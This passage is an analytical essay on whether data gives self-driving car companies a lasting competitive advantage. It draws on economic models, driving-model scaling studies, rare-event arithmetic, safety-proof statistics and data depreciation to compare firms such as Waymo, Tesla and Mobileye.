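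A large dataset can also contain the wrong kind of data. Hagiu and Wright give the example of x.ai, a start-up whose software agent arranged meetings by email. Google had vast numbers of emails and calendars, but x.ai's founder said it had no data on how people respond when an agent proposes a time. To collect that data, a company would have to send proposals and record the answers. Waymo makes the same kind of argument when it says that supervised miles can't replace driverless ones.

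### Why the last few errors matter

Self-driving cars face edge cases such as dust storms, just as search engines face unusual queries. Handling such cases badly is acceptable for a film recommender but not for a car. Hagiu and Wright therefore warn against judging a learning curve by accuracy alone. Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, might need a moderate amount of driving to reach 90 percent accuracy, much more to reach 99 percent, and far more again to reach 99.99 percent. On a chart of accuracy, the curve looks almost flat after the first stage, but most of the economic value may come at the end, when the system becomes safe enough to use widely.

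*Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020) models a system that does a task correctly with probability *p*. On average, the system completes *p / (1 − p)* tasks before its first error. Raising *p* from 0.99 to 0.999, a gain of 0.9 percentage points, increases the average run without an error from 99 tasks to 999.

The value of driving data may therefore follow an S-shaped curve. The first miles add little that anyone will pay for, the middle ones add a great deal, and eventually the gains fade. Hagiu and Wright also analyze this case and find that, before either firm reaches the steep part of the curve, the number of miles each has driven matters less than the number it still needs to get there. A firm with fewer miles can be ahead if its technology needs fewer miles to work.

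They also find that technical progress shared by both firms can widen or narrow the leader's advantage. Suppose better simulators bring two otherwise identical firms closer to a product worth buying. The leader gains more, because it will get there first and now does so sooner. If both products already work, and the same progress brings both firms closer to the top of the curve, the rival gains more, because the leader will stay ahead for less time.

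### Models in which the leader pulls away

Prüfer and Schottmüller (2021), in *Competing with Big Data*, reach a much more pessimistic conclusion about competition. Presenting an earlier version, *Competing with Big Data* (2016), they named self-driving cars among the markets they had in mind, along with search engines and maps. In their model two firms take turns investing in quality, and the better product gets more customers. Data from those customers makes the next improvement cheaper. The cost of raising quality by *x* is

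γx²/2 + αx(1 − D)

where *D* is the firm's share of customers in the previous period, γ measures how hard it is to innovate, and α measures how much data matters. Prüfer and Schottmüller illustrate the model with α at 0.4 and γ at 1. At those values, a firm with 80 percent of the customers pays 0.165 to improve by half a unit, while a firm with 20 percent pays 0.285 for the same improvement.

Over time this difference compounds. Prüfer and Schottmüller prove that, from almost any starting point, one firm eventually takes the whole market. With the values above and 30 periods, both firms can keep customers throughout only if they start with nearly equal quality. The quality gaps that allow this make up less than a fifteenth of the range in which both firms have customers at the start. The losing firm then stops trying to improve, because the leader could match any improvement at a lower cost,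 and the leader largely stops improving too. The rival couldn't solve this by hiring the leader's engineers, because the data would stay with the leader. If the firms had to share their data, their costs would be equal and the cause of the tipping would disappear.

In this model, only the previous period's customers lower the cost of innovation, so data loses its value after one period. The leader still wins because it also has more of the new data. Rivals may therefore be unable to catch up even when data ages quickly.

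A third group of economists and computer scientists studied how firms learn by trial and error. *Competing Bandits* (Aridor, Mansour and colleagues, 2020) uses a standard problem called the multi-armed bandit. Each of two firms has ten ways of serving a customer, and each way has an unknown chance of success. Customers arrive one at a time and choose the firm with the better average result over its last 100 customers. A firm learns only from its own customers.

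The simulations first appeared in *The Perils of Exploration under Competition* (2019), by Aridor, Liu and colleagues. They gave one firm a head start of 200 customers before it competed with a second firm for 2,000 more. When both firms used the best of the three learning algorithms available, the late entrant won 0.3 percent of the customers. Reputation could explain part of the leader's advantage, so the researchers reran the simulation with the leader's early reputation erased but its data kept. The entrant still won only about 1 percent. With no head start, two identical firms would have split the customers evenly on average.

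Aridor and colleagues use this result to criticise a common argument against data moats. Other economists had argued that a lead in data can't matter much because extra data brings smaller and smaller gains. But a learning curve measured on a fixed dataset doesn't show how much data a firm will get, and in a competitive market, a firm that is slightly worse may get no customers and so no data to learn from.

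The size of the effect depends heavily on how customers choose. In the simulations, everyone goes to the firm with the higher score, however small the difference. Aridor and colleagues also tried letting one customer in ten choose at random, in contests where neither firm had a long head start. When every customer chose the higher-scoring firm, the best algorithm lost to a crude one that never experiments, with about 30 percent of the market even after 10,000 customers. The random customers gave the best algorithm a small but steady supply of data, which was enough for it to take 76 percent.

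### When data is scarce and when it is plentiful

In *A Model of the Data Economy*, Farboodi and Veldkamp (2022) explain how data can have increasing returns at first and diminishing returns later. In their model, firms use data to forecast the best way to make their product. A better forecast raises quality, which makes it worthwhile to produce more, and the extra sales bring more data. For a firm with little data, this loop can make growth speed up.

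Two things eventually slow it down. A forecast error can't fall below zero, so a firm that already forecasts well has little to gain from more data. Some events also can't be forecast, however much data the firm has. A car can learn that children often play on a certain street, but it can't predict when a particular child will run out from behind a van.

A newcomer to a mature market may therefore grow slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. Farboodi and Veldkamp show that losing money at first can be sensible for such a firm, because its early sales are partly an investment in data. Their example is Amazon, which lost $2.8 billion in its first 17 quarters as a public company. The newcomer may stay small for a long time because its products are poor while everyone else's are good and cheap, but being able to buy data shortens this period.

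For driving, this suggests that a rival may struggle early on for lack of money as much as lack of data. Wayve's $2.8 billion would cover a long period of losses. But we can't use the model to predict whether one firm will dominate, because Farboodi and Veldkamp assume many small firms, none of which can influence prices.

### The assumptions behind the disagreement

| Model | Can a rival cut its price? | Is there a limit to quality? | Does a firm that is behind still get data? | Result |
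|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hagiu and Wright | Yes | Yes in the basic version | Only if it wins the sale | The firm that creates more value over time wins, even if it starts with less data |
| Prüfer and Schottmüller | No | No | Yes, but less and less | The firm that gets ahead nearly always takes the market |
| Aridor and colleagues | No | Yes | Hardly any | A small lead in data becomes a large lead in customers |
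| Farboodi and Veldkamp | No, every firm takes the market price | Yes | Yes, and it can buy more | Newcomers may grow slowly at first, and growth later levels off |

In the models of Hagiu and Wright and of Prüfer and Schottmüller, one firm ends up serving everyone, but the models differ on whether a firm that starts behind can become that firm. Prices explain much of the difference. Prüfer and Schottmüller consider services that are free to users and funded by advertising, where a rival can't attract people with a discount. Aridor and colleagues make the same assumption but suggest that a firm able to set prices might escape the spiral by compensating its early customers. Driving software isn't free, so a weaker supplier can offer carmakers a lower price or better terms.

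A limit to quality matters almost as much, but it helps only rivals that can keep learning while they are behind. Prüfer and Schottmüller say that if quality had an upper bound, the leader would slow down as it got close, and a smaller firm that still had some customers would catch up. Evans's optimism about competition depends on this ceiling. The bandit model also has a ceiling, since no firm can do better than the best of the ten options, yet the leader still takes nearly everything.

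Self-driving companies can usually collect data without first winning passengers. They pay people to drive test cars, train in simulators, and collect recordings from driver-assistance systems that customers buy for other reasons. They can also discover that an idea is bad without trying it on passengers. The bandit result therefore probably overstates the danger for driving, at least while rivals have money to spend.

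Whether driving quality has a ceiling depends partly on how you measure it. Suppose that every tenfold increase in data halves the failure rate. Failures per million miles might fall from 1 to 0.5 to 0.25, with each gain smaller than the last, while miles between failures would rise without limit, from 1 million to 2 million to 4 million. Someone who drives 10,000 miles a year would hardly notice if failures went from one a century to one every two centuries, but a company whose cars drive 100 million miles a year would notice having 50 failures instead of 100.

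### A worked example with a safety floor

A discount can make up for a less comfortable ride, but not for failing to meet a legal safety minimum. A safety floor can therefore prevent the weaker firm from saving itself by cutting prices, as it does in Hagiu and Wright's model. The following numbers are illustrative.

Suppose the failure rate is inversely proportional to the amount of data raised to the power 0.3. Ten times the data then cuts the rate roughly in half, because 10 to the power 0.3 is about 2. The leader's system fails once in 2 million miles and the rival's once in 1 million, so if both learn equally well from each mile, the leader has about ten times as much data.

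| Safety floor: no more than one failure in | Leader | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 miles | May sell | May sell |
| 1.5 million miles | May sell | May not sell until it has about 3.9 times its present data |

With the lower floor, the leader's tenfold lead in data excludes no competitors, and the leader profits from it only if buyers will pay more for extra safety. With the higher floor, the same lead gives the leader a temporary monopoly.

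The rival has to make its system 1.5 times as safe, which takes about 3.9 times its present data (1.5 to the power 1/0.3). It doesn't need to match the leader's data, and the target doesn't change as the leader gets further ahead, unless the regulator raises it. If the rival's total data doubles every year, it will qualify in just under two years. If it keeps collecting at the same steady rate that gave it its present data in three years, it will need more than eight. The floor may slow it down further, since a company that can't operate without a human driver can't collect driverless miles.

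Better technology can end the leader's monopoly without any new driving. Tucker and colleagues study improvements in data efficiency, meaning better performance from the same amount of data. They describe an access effect, in which more firms can reach a particular level of performance, and a performance effect, in which every firm does better with the data it has. Suppose a new training method makes each mile of data as useful as four were before. The rival's system now fails once in about 1.5 million miles and just clears the higher floor. The leader's fails once in about 3 million, so it is still twice as safe but no longer has a monopoly.

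If the floor had been one failure in 3 million miles, the same training method would have had the opposite result, allowing only the leader to sell when neither firm could before. The rival would need almost ten times its present data to follow. Tucker and colleagues call this a threshold effect and use self-driving cars as their example. Better data efficiency can concentrate a market if it lifts only a few firms above the floor.

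The leader's relative advantage shrinks if an improvement adds the same amount of data to both firms instead of multiplying what each has. Suppose that, instead of the new training method, both firms get a public dataset three times the size of the rival's current data. The rival again reaches about 1.5 million miles between failures, but the leader, which had ten times as much data, reaches only about 2.2 million. The leader's system goes from twice as safe as the rival's to about 1.4 times as safe.

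All these results are sensitive to the exponent. The rival needs 3.9 times its present data to reach the floor of 1.5 million miles if the exponent is 0.3. It would need 2.25 times its present data if the exponent were 0.5, and about 15 times if it were 0.15.

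## Estimating how much driving improves with more data

The exponents in that example were illustrative. Since late 2024, researchers at several companies have measured real ones by training the same driving model on larger and larger datasets. More data clearly helps, but the gains often shrink early. Even the largest datasets tested contain far less driving than a big fleet records.

Researchers usually describe the learning curve with a formula they call a scaling law:

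error = E + c / Dᵇ

*D* is the amount of data, *c* is a constant, and the exponent *b* sets how quickly the error falls. *E* is the residual error, which would remain even with unlimited data. Ten times the data removes 37 percent of the error above *E* if *b* is 0.2, and 60 percent if *b* is 0.4.

There are two ways to test the model. In an open-loop test, it receives a recorded scene and predicts the path the human driver took over the next few seconds. The error is the distance between the predicted path and the real one. In a closed-loop test, the model drives, usually in a simulator, so its mistakes change the situations it faces next. If it drifts half a metre towards the kerb, its next decision starts from there, and the human drivers it learned from may never have been in that position.

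### Three large scaling studies

*Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested a camera-and-lidar model from the Chinese carmaker Li Auto. *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Naumann, Gu and colleagues, 2025), from Nvidia, tested a simpler model that turns camera images directly into a path.

*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) used much more data, from Waymo cars driven by people. Its model takes in a description of the road, the traffic lights and nearby road users rather than images, and predicts how eight of those road users will move over the next 11 seconds.

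| Study | Largest dataset | Fitted exponent | Did closed-loop driving improve too? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | 4 million demonstrations, about 30,000 hours | 0.188 | Partly. Gains in safety and comfort slowed early |
| Naumann and colleagues | 8,192 hours, over 400,000 km | About 0.4, plus a large residual error | Only up to 256 hours |
| Baniodeh and colleagues | 447,000 hours, 5.6 million miles | 0.44 for data and 0.63 for model size, both relative to computing power | Yes, failures kept falling |

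Unlike the exponents in the other rows, those in the last row measure how the best model size and dataset size grow with computing power. Baniodeh and colleagues found that with ten times the computing power, the best model was about 4.3 times as large and the best dataset about 2.8 times as large. These figures are useful for planning a training run, but they don't show how fast errors fall with data alone.

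Li Auto's exponent means that ten times the data cuts the average open-loop error by 35 percent. Nvidia's exponent is steeper, but its fitted curve has such a large residual error that going from 8,192 hours to unlimited data would cut the error by only about 7 percent. Naumann and colleagues estimate that a 1 percent improvement would take about 4,000 more hours, and a 5 percent improvement about 273,000. These estimates may be too low, because the group's earlier predictions from smaller datasets tended to understate how much data the model would need.

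All of these datasets are small compared with Tesla's. At the rate Elluswamy gave, Tesla's fleet takes about two and a half hours to produce as many hours of driving as Waymo's whole study used. Using these curves to compare Tesla with Waymo therefore requires extrapolating a long way.

### Why the learning curves flatten

Part of the flattening comes from the size of the models. When Naumann and colleagues replaced their image-processing network with a larger one, the new network matched the smaller one's best result with about 3,000 hours of data instead of 8,192. The residual error they had measured therefore reflected the small network's inability to use more data, not a limit on driving in general.

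Nvidia's later model shows a similar plateau. In tests reported in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), going from 100,000 to 500,000 video segments cut the error by 13.4 percent, but using 2 million brought the total reduction to only 14.0 percent. The researchers used a small version of the model and the same number of training steps each time. The fixed amount of training may matter a lot, because *How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?* (2026) reports that, for models that generate driving video, longer training is the fastest way to improve a model of a given size.

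How much a model improves with more data also depends on what it learns to predict. *DriveVLA-W0* (Li, Shang and colleagues, 2025) compared models that learn only to copy a driver's actions with models that also learn to predict the next camera image. An image contains far more information than a steering path, so models that predict images learn more from each recording. In one design, increasing the training data from 700,000 to 70 million frames cut the error by 4 percent for the action-only model and by 34 percent for the model that also predicted images.

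Li and colleagues conclude that predicting images makes large datasets more valuable. Their second design supports this less well, because the same increase in data cut the error by 22 percent without image prediction and 21 percent with it, although collisions still fell further with image prediction. They also tested on only 100 scenarios, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

Problems with the data can also limit improvement. *STELLAR* (2026), a study of models that detect objects around the car, found that more data always helped, but by less and less. It attributes the shrinking gains to errors in the automatic labels and to how repetitive ordinary driving is. In Nvidia's dataset, nearly 92 percent of the recordings show a car only keeping to its lane.

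These results suggest that a better model can either strengthen or weaken a data lead. It can make the leader's unused recordings valuable again, but a rival with the better model may need less than half as much data to match the leader, as Nvidia's larger network did.

### From predicting to driving

Li Auto's closed-loop test used 100 recorded scenes rebuilt in a simulator. With more data, the model got steadily better at following its route and making progress. Its safety score rose quickly at first, but the gains slowed between 200,000 and 700,000 demonstrations. Zheng and colleagues suspect that once a model drives reasonably well, small errors in its path rarely affect safety, and that further gains have to come from covering more kinds of situations. They also warn that the open-loop and closed-loop tests weren't fully matched, so some of the difference between their results may come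 from the tests themselves.

Nvidia's plateau came much sooner. On two simulated highway routes with little traffic, the average distance the model drove before leaving the road levelled off at about one kilometre, and neither more data nor a larger planning network helped. Careful drivers seldom drift out of their lane, so recordings of them contain few examples of how to get back. Another thousand hours of careful driving would have much the same gap. Naumann and colleagues suggest adding examples of these recoveries to the training data, or letting the model practise in a simulator.

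The Waymo study is the best evidence that scale improves driving itself. Baniodeh and colleagues ran each model through 30-second simulated scenarios and counted a run as a failure if the model caused a collision or travelled much more or less far than the human driver had. Failures kept falling as the models grew. But data, model size and computing power all grew together, so the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from data. The failure measure also partly reflects how closely a model matched the human driver, rather than how safely it drove.

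It is also unclear how far Waymo's result applies to other systems. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published results for different driving models. Across seven of them, average path error had no statistically significant relation to closed-loop performance. A newer open-loop score, which penalises collisions and leaving the road, had a rank correlation of 0.90 with closed-loop performance across eight models. So a falling path error may be a useful sign within one company's family of models, but a carmaker shouldn't use path error to choose between suppliers.

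### What an average hides

Suppose a situation occurs once in 10 million miles, and a model predicts a path that is 20 metres off for three seconds. At 30 miles an hour, 10 million miles take about 1.2 billion seconds, so the mistake raises the average error by 50 nanometres, roughly a thousandth of the width of a human hair. No test based on averages would detect that increase, but the mistake could kill someone. Rare search queries cause a similar measurement problem, but a bad answer there usually wastes only a little of someone's time.

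Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, looked for this kind of hidden weakness. They trained models on nine-second scenes from a public Waymo dataset. The scores of the model that learned by imitation nearly stopped improving after about 20,000 scenes, or 50 hours of driving. The researchers then trained a simple classifier to work out, from the model's internal numbers, where the model expected nearby cars to go.

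With more data, the models got better at ignoring distant cars that didn't matter. But in near-collisions they still picked out the dangerous car too late. They also drove worse when the researchers removed other cars at random, even though an emptier road should be easier, which suggests the models relied partly on irrelevant cues. The average scores had shown little sign of these problems. When the researchers corrected a mistaken prediction inside the model, its planned path usually became safer, so better prediction of other cars would probably help in the cases that matter.

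### The arithmetic of rare events

A fleet that drives 150 million miles a year encounters a once-in-10-million-mile event about 15 times a year, while one that drives 10 billion miles encounters it about 1,000 times. Whether this gives the larger fleet a useful advantage depends on how much the extra 985 or so examples improve its driving.

An experiment by Zheng and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much more data helps. They took two kinds of manoeuvre their model handled badly, both involving moves on or off side roads, and increased the number of examples while keeping the total dataset the same size. Doubling the examples cut the open-loop error in those situations by 9.7 to 16.9 percent, and quadrupling them cut it by 22.8 to 32.9 percent. These reductions correspond to a power-law exponent of roughly 0.2.

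If the same exponent held from 15 examples to 1,000, the error would fall by about 57 percent. Most of that drop would come early, with the sixteenth example cutting the error by 1.3 percent and the thousandth by 0.02 percent. After ten years, the smaller fleet could also have 150 examples to learn from, as long as the old ones stayed useful.

But the larger fleet also encounters kinds of event that the smaller one has never seen. Suppose, for illustration, that kinds of event that are ten times rarer are also ten times as numerous. The events in each row of the table then together add up to one per million miles, so every row matters equally.

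| Each kind occurs once in | Number of kinds | Share met in a year by a fleet driving 150 million miles | Share met in a year by a fleet driving 10 billion miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million miles | 10 | 100% | 100% |
| 100 million miles | 100 | 78% | 100% |
| 1 billion miles | 1,000 | 14% | 100% |
| 10 billion miles | 10,000 | 1.5% | 63% |

If very rare events make up much of the total danger, the larger fleet keeps a big advantage, because there is always a row of rarer events in which it has some examples and its rival has almost none. If they make up only a small part, the advantage fades after the first row or two. Nobody outside the companies knows which case is closer to the truth, and the companies may not know either.

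The table also assumes that a model must learn each kind of event separately, which overstates how much it needs to see. A car should respond in much the same way to a ladder or a mattress falling off a truck. Zheng and colleagues found that, as the training data grew, their model got better at handling new situations by combining what it had already learned. A company needs to record fewer rare events as its model improves at this.

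### Choosing the right miles

Most driving data improves a model so little that careful selection can replace a lot of it. *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems* (Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) sorts ten-second clips into groups, estimates a learning curve for each group, and keeps adding clips from whichever group has the largest predicted gain. It scores the model on nine measures, including collisions, traffic lights and lane keeping.

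With one dataset, the method needed less than a fifth as many added clips as random selection to reach the same score. With a second dataset, which other researchers had already filtered for difficult driving, it still needed 60 to 70 percent fewer. In a version that grouped clips by their content, the model did as well with 2,400 added clips as with all 4,141. But in one test, a common method that picks the clips the model is least certain about needed eight times as many clips as random selection.

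The benefit of adding clips also varied by city. Clips from Boston and Singapore helped most at first, those from Pittsburgh kept helping for longer, and those from Las Vegas helped least. A company with a billion miles from one city may therefore learn less than a company with far fewer miles from many. Researchers can't learn much about this from public data because even the larger public datasets come from a small number of cities or regions, according to *Autonomous Driving Research Requires a Community-Driven Data Paradigm* (2026).

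A rival that selects its training data well could match a leader that selects carelessly while using about a fifth as much data. But the leader can select carefully too, and has more to choose from. If both select well, ordinary miles matter little, and the lead depends on how many different rare events each company has recorded and can find in its archives.

Companies can also learn from the cars around their own. A model that Baniodeh and colleagues trained only on the movements of other road users could predict the path of Waymo's own car. Ten miles of observing others were as useful as two to three miles of recorded driving by Waymo's own drivers. All of the recordings came from Waymo's cars, so footage from a different vehicle might be less useful. Still, a test car in busy traffic may collect much more useful data than its own driving provides.

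### Waymo's "false summit" argument

In August 2026 Waymo argued that improving a driver-assistance system until it can drive alone is a "false summit", a peak that looks like the top of the mountain until you get there. Waymo argues that neither supervised nor simulated miles can replace driverless ones.

Srikanth Thirumalai, the Waymo executive who wrote the argument, describes Tesla's strategy in it without naming the company. He said Waymo had tried systems that go straight from sensors to steering, but they did not meet its safety standard, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Axios notes that the standards Waymo wants for the industry would favour a company with Waymo's long head start, and that rapid advances in AI could still make a faster route to self-driving possible.

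Tesla's supporters answer that the ability to generalise matters most. They argue that a system that has learned to drive well in enough places can drive anywhere, so Tesla could expand very quickly and overtake Waymo. Electrek's *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving* finds no clear evidence that this is happening. By July 2026, about a year after launching its robotaxi service, Tesla had driven 380,000 unsupervised miles, about as many as Waymo drives in a day. Tesla's fleet has driven 10 billion supervised miles, but this has so far led to little unsupervised driving, although Tesla may also be expanding slowly for reasons unrelated to its data.

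Tesla has about 50 supervised miles for every driverless mile of Waymo's, but supervised recordings of a mistake usually end before the outcome, and adding more of them doesn't supply the missing outcomes. Tesla's data therefore can't be valued by counting each supervised mile as a fixed fraction of a driverless one. If it could, Tesla's data would be worth more in total as long as that fraction was above a fiftieth.

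Driver takeovers are still useful for finding problems. Each one marks a moment in the recording when a person disagreed with the software, and Tesla doesn't have to pay anyone to find these moments. Many will be false alarms, such as when a driver wanted to park somewhere else.

Waymo's research gives some support to Tesla's side. The scaling study by Baniodeh and colleagues used only miles driven by people, and the models kept improving in closed-loop tests. *Lao Siji* (2026) started with openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that could follow a lane but not turn at junctions. After extra training in a simulator, it became competitive in simulation with other systems that drive the whole route. So driver assistance can be a useful starting point, but simulator results can't show whether it can lead to driving without a person.

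Waymo's argument is probably strongest about the last stage of development. A system may learn most of what it needs from human driving, and driverless miles may then expose the remaining mistakes. If so, a rival with a large supervised fleet could catch up on most of the learning, but it would still have to start driverless service cautiously and build up experience there.

### Miles for training and miles for proof

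A company also needs miles to show that its system is safe. A rival can buy training data or generate it in a simulator, but its safety record has to come from its own system driving on real roads.

The rule of three is a statistical shortcut for judging a record with no failures. If a system has one fatal crash every *N* miles on average, its chance of driving *m* miles without one is about e^(−m/N), which drops to 5 percent when *m* is three times *N*. So if a system drives 3*N* miles without a fatal crash, we can be 95 percent confident that its true rate is below one per *N* miles.

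Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied this to American roads, where about 1.09 people died per 100 million miles driven, or one every 92 million. Three times that distance is about 275 million miles. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover it.

One fatal crash raises the required distance to about 435 million miles. Even if Waymo's 200 million driverless miles had included no deaths, they would show only that its rate was below one death per 67 million miles, which isn't enough to prove it better than the human average. With no deaths, Tesla's 380,000 unsupervised miles would show a rate below one per 127,000 miles or so.

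Evidence on less serious crashes comes much sooner because they happen more often. If human drivers have a certain kind of crash once every million miles, three million miles without one are enough to show that a system does better. Regulators and customers can learn a lot about minor crashes and injuries while there is still little evidence on deaths. They then have to assume that a system that causes fewer injuries also causes fewer deaths, which is likely but not certain.

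The calculation also assumes that the system stays the same. When a company updates its software, miles driven with the old version are good evidence of safety only if the new version is at least as safe. Waymo tests each version in simulation before installing it, which helps, but a simulator can miss the rare events that the new software handles badly. A leader's safety record is therefore weaker evidence about its current software than it appears to be.

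The need to prove safety gives the leader an advantage, because a newcomer has no safety record to show. But as with a fixed safety floor, the amount of proof required does not increase as the leader drives more miles. A rival with a fleet as active as Waymo's would cover 275 million miles in about two years. Its main difficulty would be getting permission and money to put that many driverless cars on the road before it had proved they were safe.

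Proving that one good system is slightly better than another is much harder. Suppose one system has one fatal crash per 100 million miles and another has 0.8. Each would need to drive about 35 billion miles for a standard statistical test to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Even if the leader's data cut its cars' fatal crash rate by 20 percent, nobody could show this from fatal crashes alone for years.

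### Whether there is a ceiling

Evans expected driving to reach a point where more data would hardly matter, and the learning curves support this prediction for ordinary driving. Nvidia's models, Li Auto's safety scores and the imitation model that Jeon and colleagues tested all improved quickly and then slowed. Waymo's curve also flattens, and it is fitted much better by a formula that assumes some error will remain however much data is added.

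There are also reasons to expect a limit to how much driving can improve with more data. Some crashes are beyond any driver's control, as when a speeding car hits one waiting at a red light. Driving may also require much less knowledge than language does. Baniodeh and colleagues found that, for the same computing power, the best driving model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model. They suspect that driving depends more on judging space and movement than on storing facts. But they also found that driving models need more examples for their size, perhaps because so much of the data shows cars going straight.

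The case against a ceiling is that every plateau so far may have come more from the design of the experiment than from a limit on how much driving can improve. Nvidia's larger network learned more from the same recordings, and predicting images helped one of Li and colleagues' models keep improving. Baniodeh and colleagues think their residual error may come from too little data, overlapping examples and a simplified description of the scene. Average performance can also stop improving while a system is still learning to avoid fatal crashes, which happen once in 100 million miles.

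The evidence for a ceiling is therefore fairly good for everyday driving, where a few million well-chosen miles may be enough for most of the benefit. Hardly anyone has measured whether there is a ceiling for rare cases. Any data moat in driving is more likely to come from rare events and driverless experience than from total miles, so Tesla's 10 billion miles are weaker evidence of a lasting lead than they seem. None of these studies compared how often the same software failed badly when trained on 200 million miles and on 10 billion.

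## Estimating how quickly driving data loses its value

Old driving data gradually becomes less useful as streets, cars and cameras change, but a count of total miles gives a mile driven in 2019 the same weight as one driven last week. The depreciation rate is the share of its usefulness that data loses each year. If the rate is high, a leader's archive soon stops being an advantage, and a newcomer only has to match what the leader collects from now on.

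### Measuring the value of old data

*Time Dependency, Data Flow, and Competitive Advantage* (Valavi, Hestness and colleagues, 2021) measures how quickly posts from the discussion site Reddit lose their value as data. None of its evidence comes from driving, but its method could be applied to driving data too.

They trained a small language model to predict the next word in posts from one period, then tested it on posts from a later one. They worked out how much text from the later period would have produced equally good predictions. If 100 megabytes of old text did only as well as 50 megabytes of fresh text, the old text had lost half its value. They repeated this for different periods and topics, and fitted a curve to the text's decline in value for each topic.

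| Topic | Time to lose half its value | Loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| History | Over 100 years | 0.4% |
| Relationships | 67 years | 1% |
| Technology | 13 years | 5% |
| All of Reddit | 8.2 years | 8% |
| Politics | 4.6 years | 14% |
| World news | 3.0 years | 21% |
| Hockey | 2.8 years | 22% |

The figures for history and relationships are long extrapolations, since the topic data covers only 2012 to 2018. The value also didn't always decline smoothly. Political posts from 2012 lost most of their value in 2015 and early 2016, as a new presidential campaign began, while the value of old hockey posts rose and fell with the seasons.

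When data ages, collecting more old data eventually stops helping. A model could not learn who would run for president in 2016 from posts written in 2012, however many it was trained on. Valavi and colleagues show that deleting the oldest data can even improve predictions. They conclude that where data ages quickly, a steady flow of new data matters more than a large stock.

A self-driving company with dated recordings could run the same test. It would train one model on drives from 2022 and others on different amounts of driving from 2026, then compare them on new drives. No one seems to have published such a result, so any single depreciation rate for driving data is a guess.

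### A leader and a newcomer over five years

The effect of a given rate is easy to calculate:

next year's useful stock = this year's useful stock × (1 − depreciation) + new data

Suppose a leader starts with 1,000 units of data and a newcomer with none, and each adds 100 units a year. After five years they have:

| Depreciation per year | Leader | Newcomer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,500 | 500 | 3 to 1 |
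| 10% | 1,000 | 410 | 2.4 to 1 |
| 20% | 664 | 336 | 2 to 1 |
| 50% | 225 | 194 | 1.16 to 1 |

Only 31 of the leader's original 1,000 units are left if data loses 50 percent of its value each year. If failures fall with data at the exponent of 0.3 used in the earlier example, the newcomer's system would fail about 5 percent more often than the leader's, compared with 39 percent more often with no depreciation.

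But 50 percent a year is much faster than the rate for any of the Reddit topics above. At 20 percent, roughly the rate for world news, the leader still has twice as much useful data after five years. So anyone who argues that depreciation will erase a lead within a few years needs to show that driving data loses value faster than world news does.

A single rate can also mislead, because an archive contains data that ages at different speeds. Suppose half of the leader's 1,000 units lose 50 percent a year and the other half lose 5 percent. Applying the average rate of 27.5 percent would leave 200 units after five years. About 400 would actually remain, nearly all from the slow half, because the fast-aging data disappears early and the rest continues to lose only 5 percent a year.

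### Maps and roadworks

Maps go out of date when the road changes, such as when someone repaints a lane. *Trust, but Verify* (2022) looked for such changes in five months of fleet data from several cities, dividing the maps into squares 30 metres wide. Up to 7 in every 1,000 squares had a change to their lanes or pedestrian crossings during that period. At that rate, less than 2 percent of squares would change in a year.

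But a map that is 98 percent correct can be much less than 98 percent as useful, because the map doesn't show which squares are wrong. The study estimated the chance of encountering a changed square at about 5.5 in 100,000, or roughly one every 340 miles. At that rate, Waymo's fleet, which drives 380,000 miles a day, would encounter more than a thousand a day. Data on temporary roadworks loses its value even faster, since a record of a closed lane is useless once the lane reopens.

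Companies used to make these maps mainly by sending out survey cars with expensive sensors. Amnon Shashua, Mobileye's chief executive, put the cost at about $10 million per city, according to UKi Media & Events. Nimrod Nehushtan, another Mobileye executive, said in an interview published by the company that without updates such a map might be useful on day one but "will start to deteriorate".

Mobileye sells an alternative, a crowd-sourced map. Customers' cars use their front cameras to record where the kerbs, lanes and crossings are and how people usually drive there, and Mobileye uses this data to update the map for every connected car. Mobileye (2026) says that more than 8 million vehicles covered 34 billion miles for the map in 2025, and that the map includes over 95 percent of public roads in the United States and Europe. According to Business Wire, the system was covering about 15 million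 kilometres a day in December 2020, or 3.4 billion miles a year, so the annual distance has grown about tenfold in five years.

Measured in miles, Mobileye collects data about three times as fast as Tesla's supervised fleet. But Shashua said each car sends only about 10 kilobytes per kilometre, less than a typical photograph. That is enough to show that a crossing has moved, but too little to train a network like Tesla's. A company can therefore lead in fresh map data without leading in training data.

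A bigger fleet keeps a map fresher, but each added car helps less. If one contributing car passes a junction every hour, Mobileye could learn of a change within about an hour. With ten times as many cars it could learn within six minutes, which hardly matters if the new layout will last for years. *Assessing the Impact of Fleet Size on Crowdsourced Mapping* (2026) notes that the data is noisy and sensors vary in quality, so in practice a company needs several passes to confirm a change. *Recruiting Heterogeneous Crowdsource Vehicles for Updating a High-definition Map* (2026) treats fleet size as a trade-off between the profit lost to an outdated map and the cost of recruiting more cars, so at some point another car costs more than the extra freshness is worth.

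Carmakers can also share map data. Five of the world's ten largest contribute to Mobileye's map, so competitors are already pooling their data through a supplier, much as Evans expected. A new mapping company would have a hard time matching this map, but a new carmaker may be able to buy access to it.

Cars may eventually need less of this data. *Online Mapping for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes systems that map lanes and crossings from the car's own sensors as it drives. These maps are always current, but they can't show what is around the next corner.

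### New cameras and old recordings

A driving recording shows the road from where the cameras were mounted on the car. When a company moves the cameras on a new car, its old recordings no longer match the view from that car.

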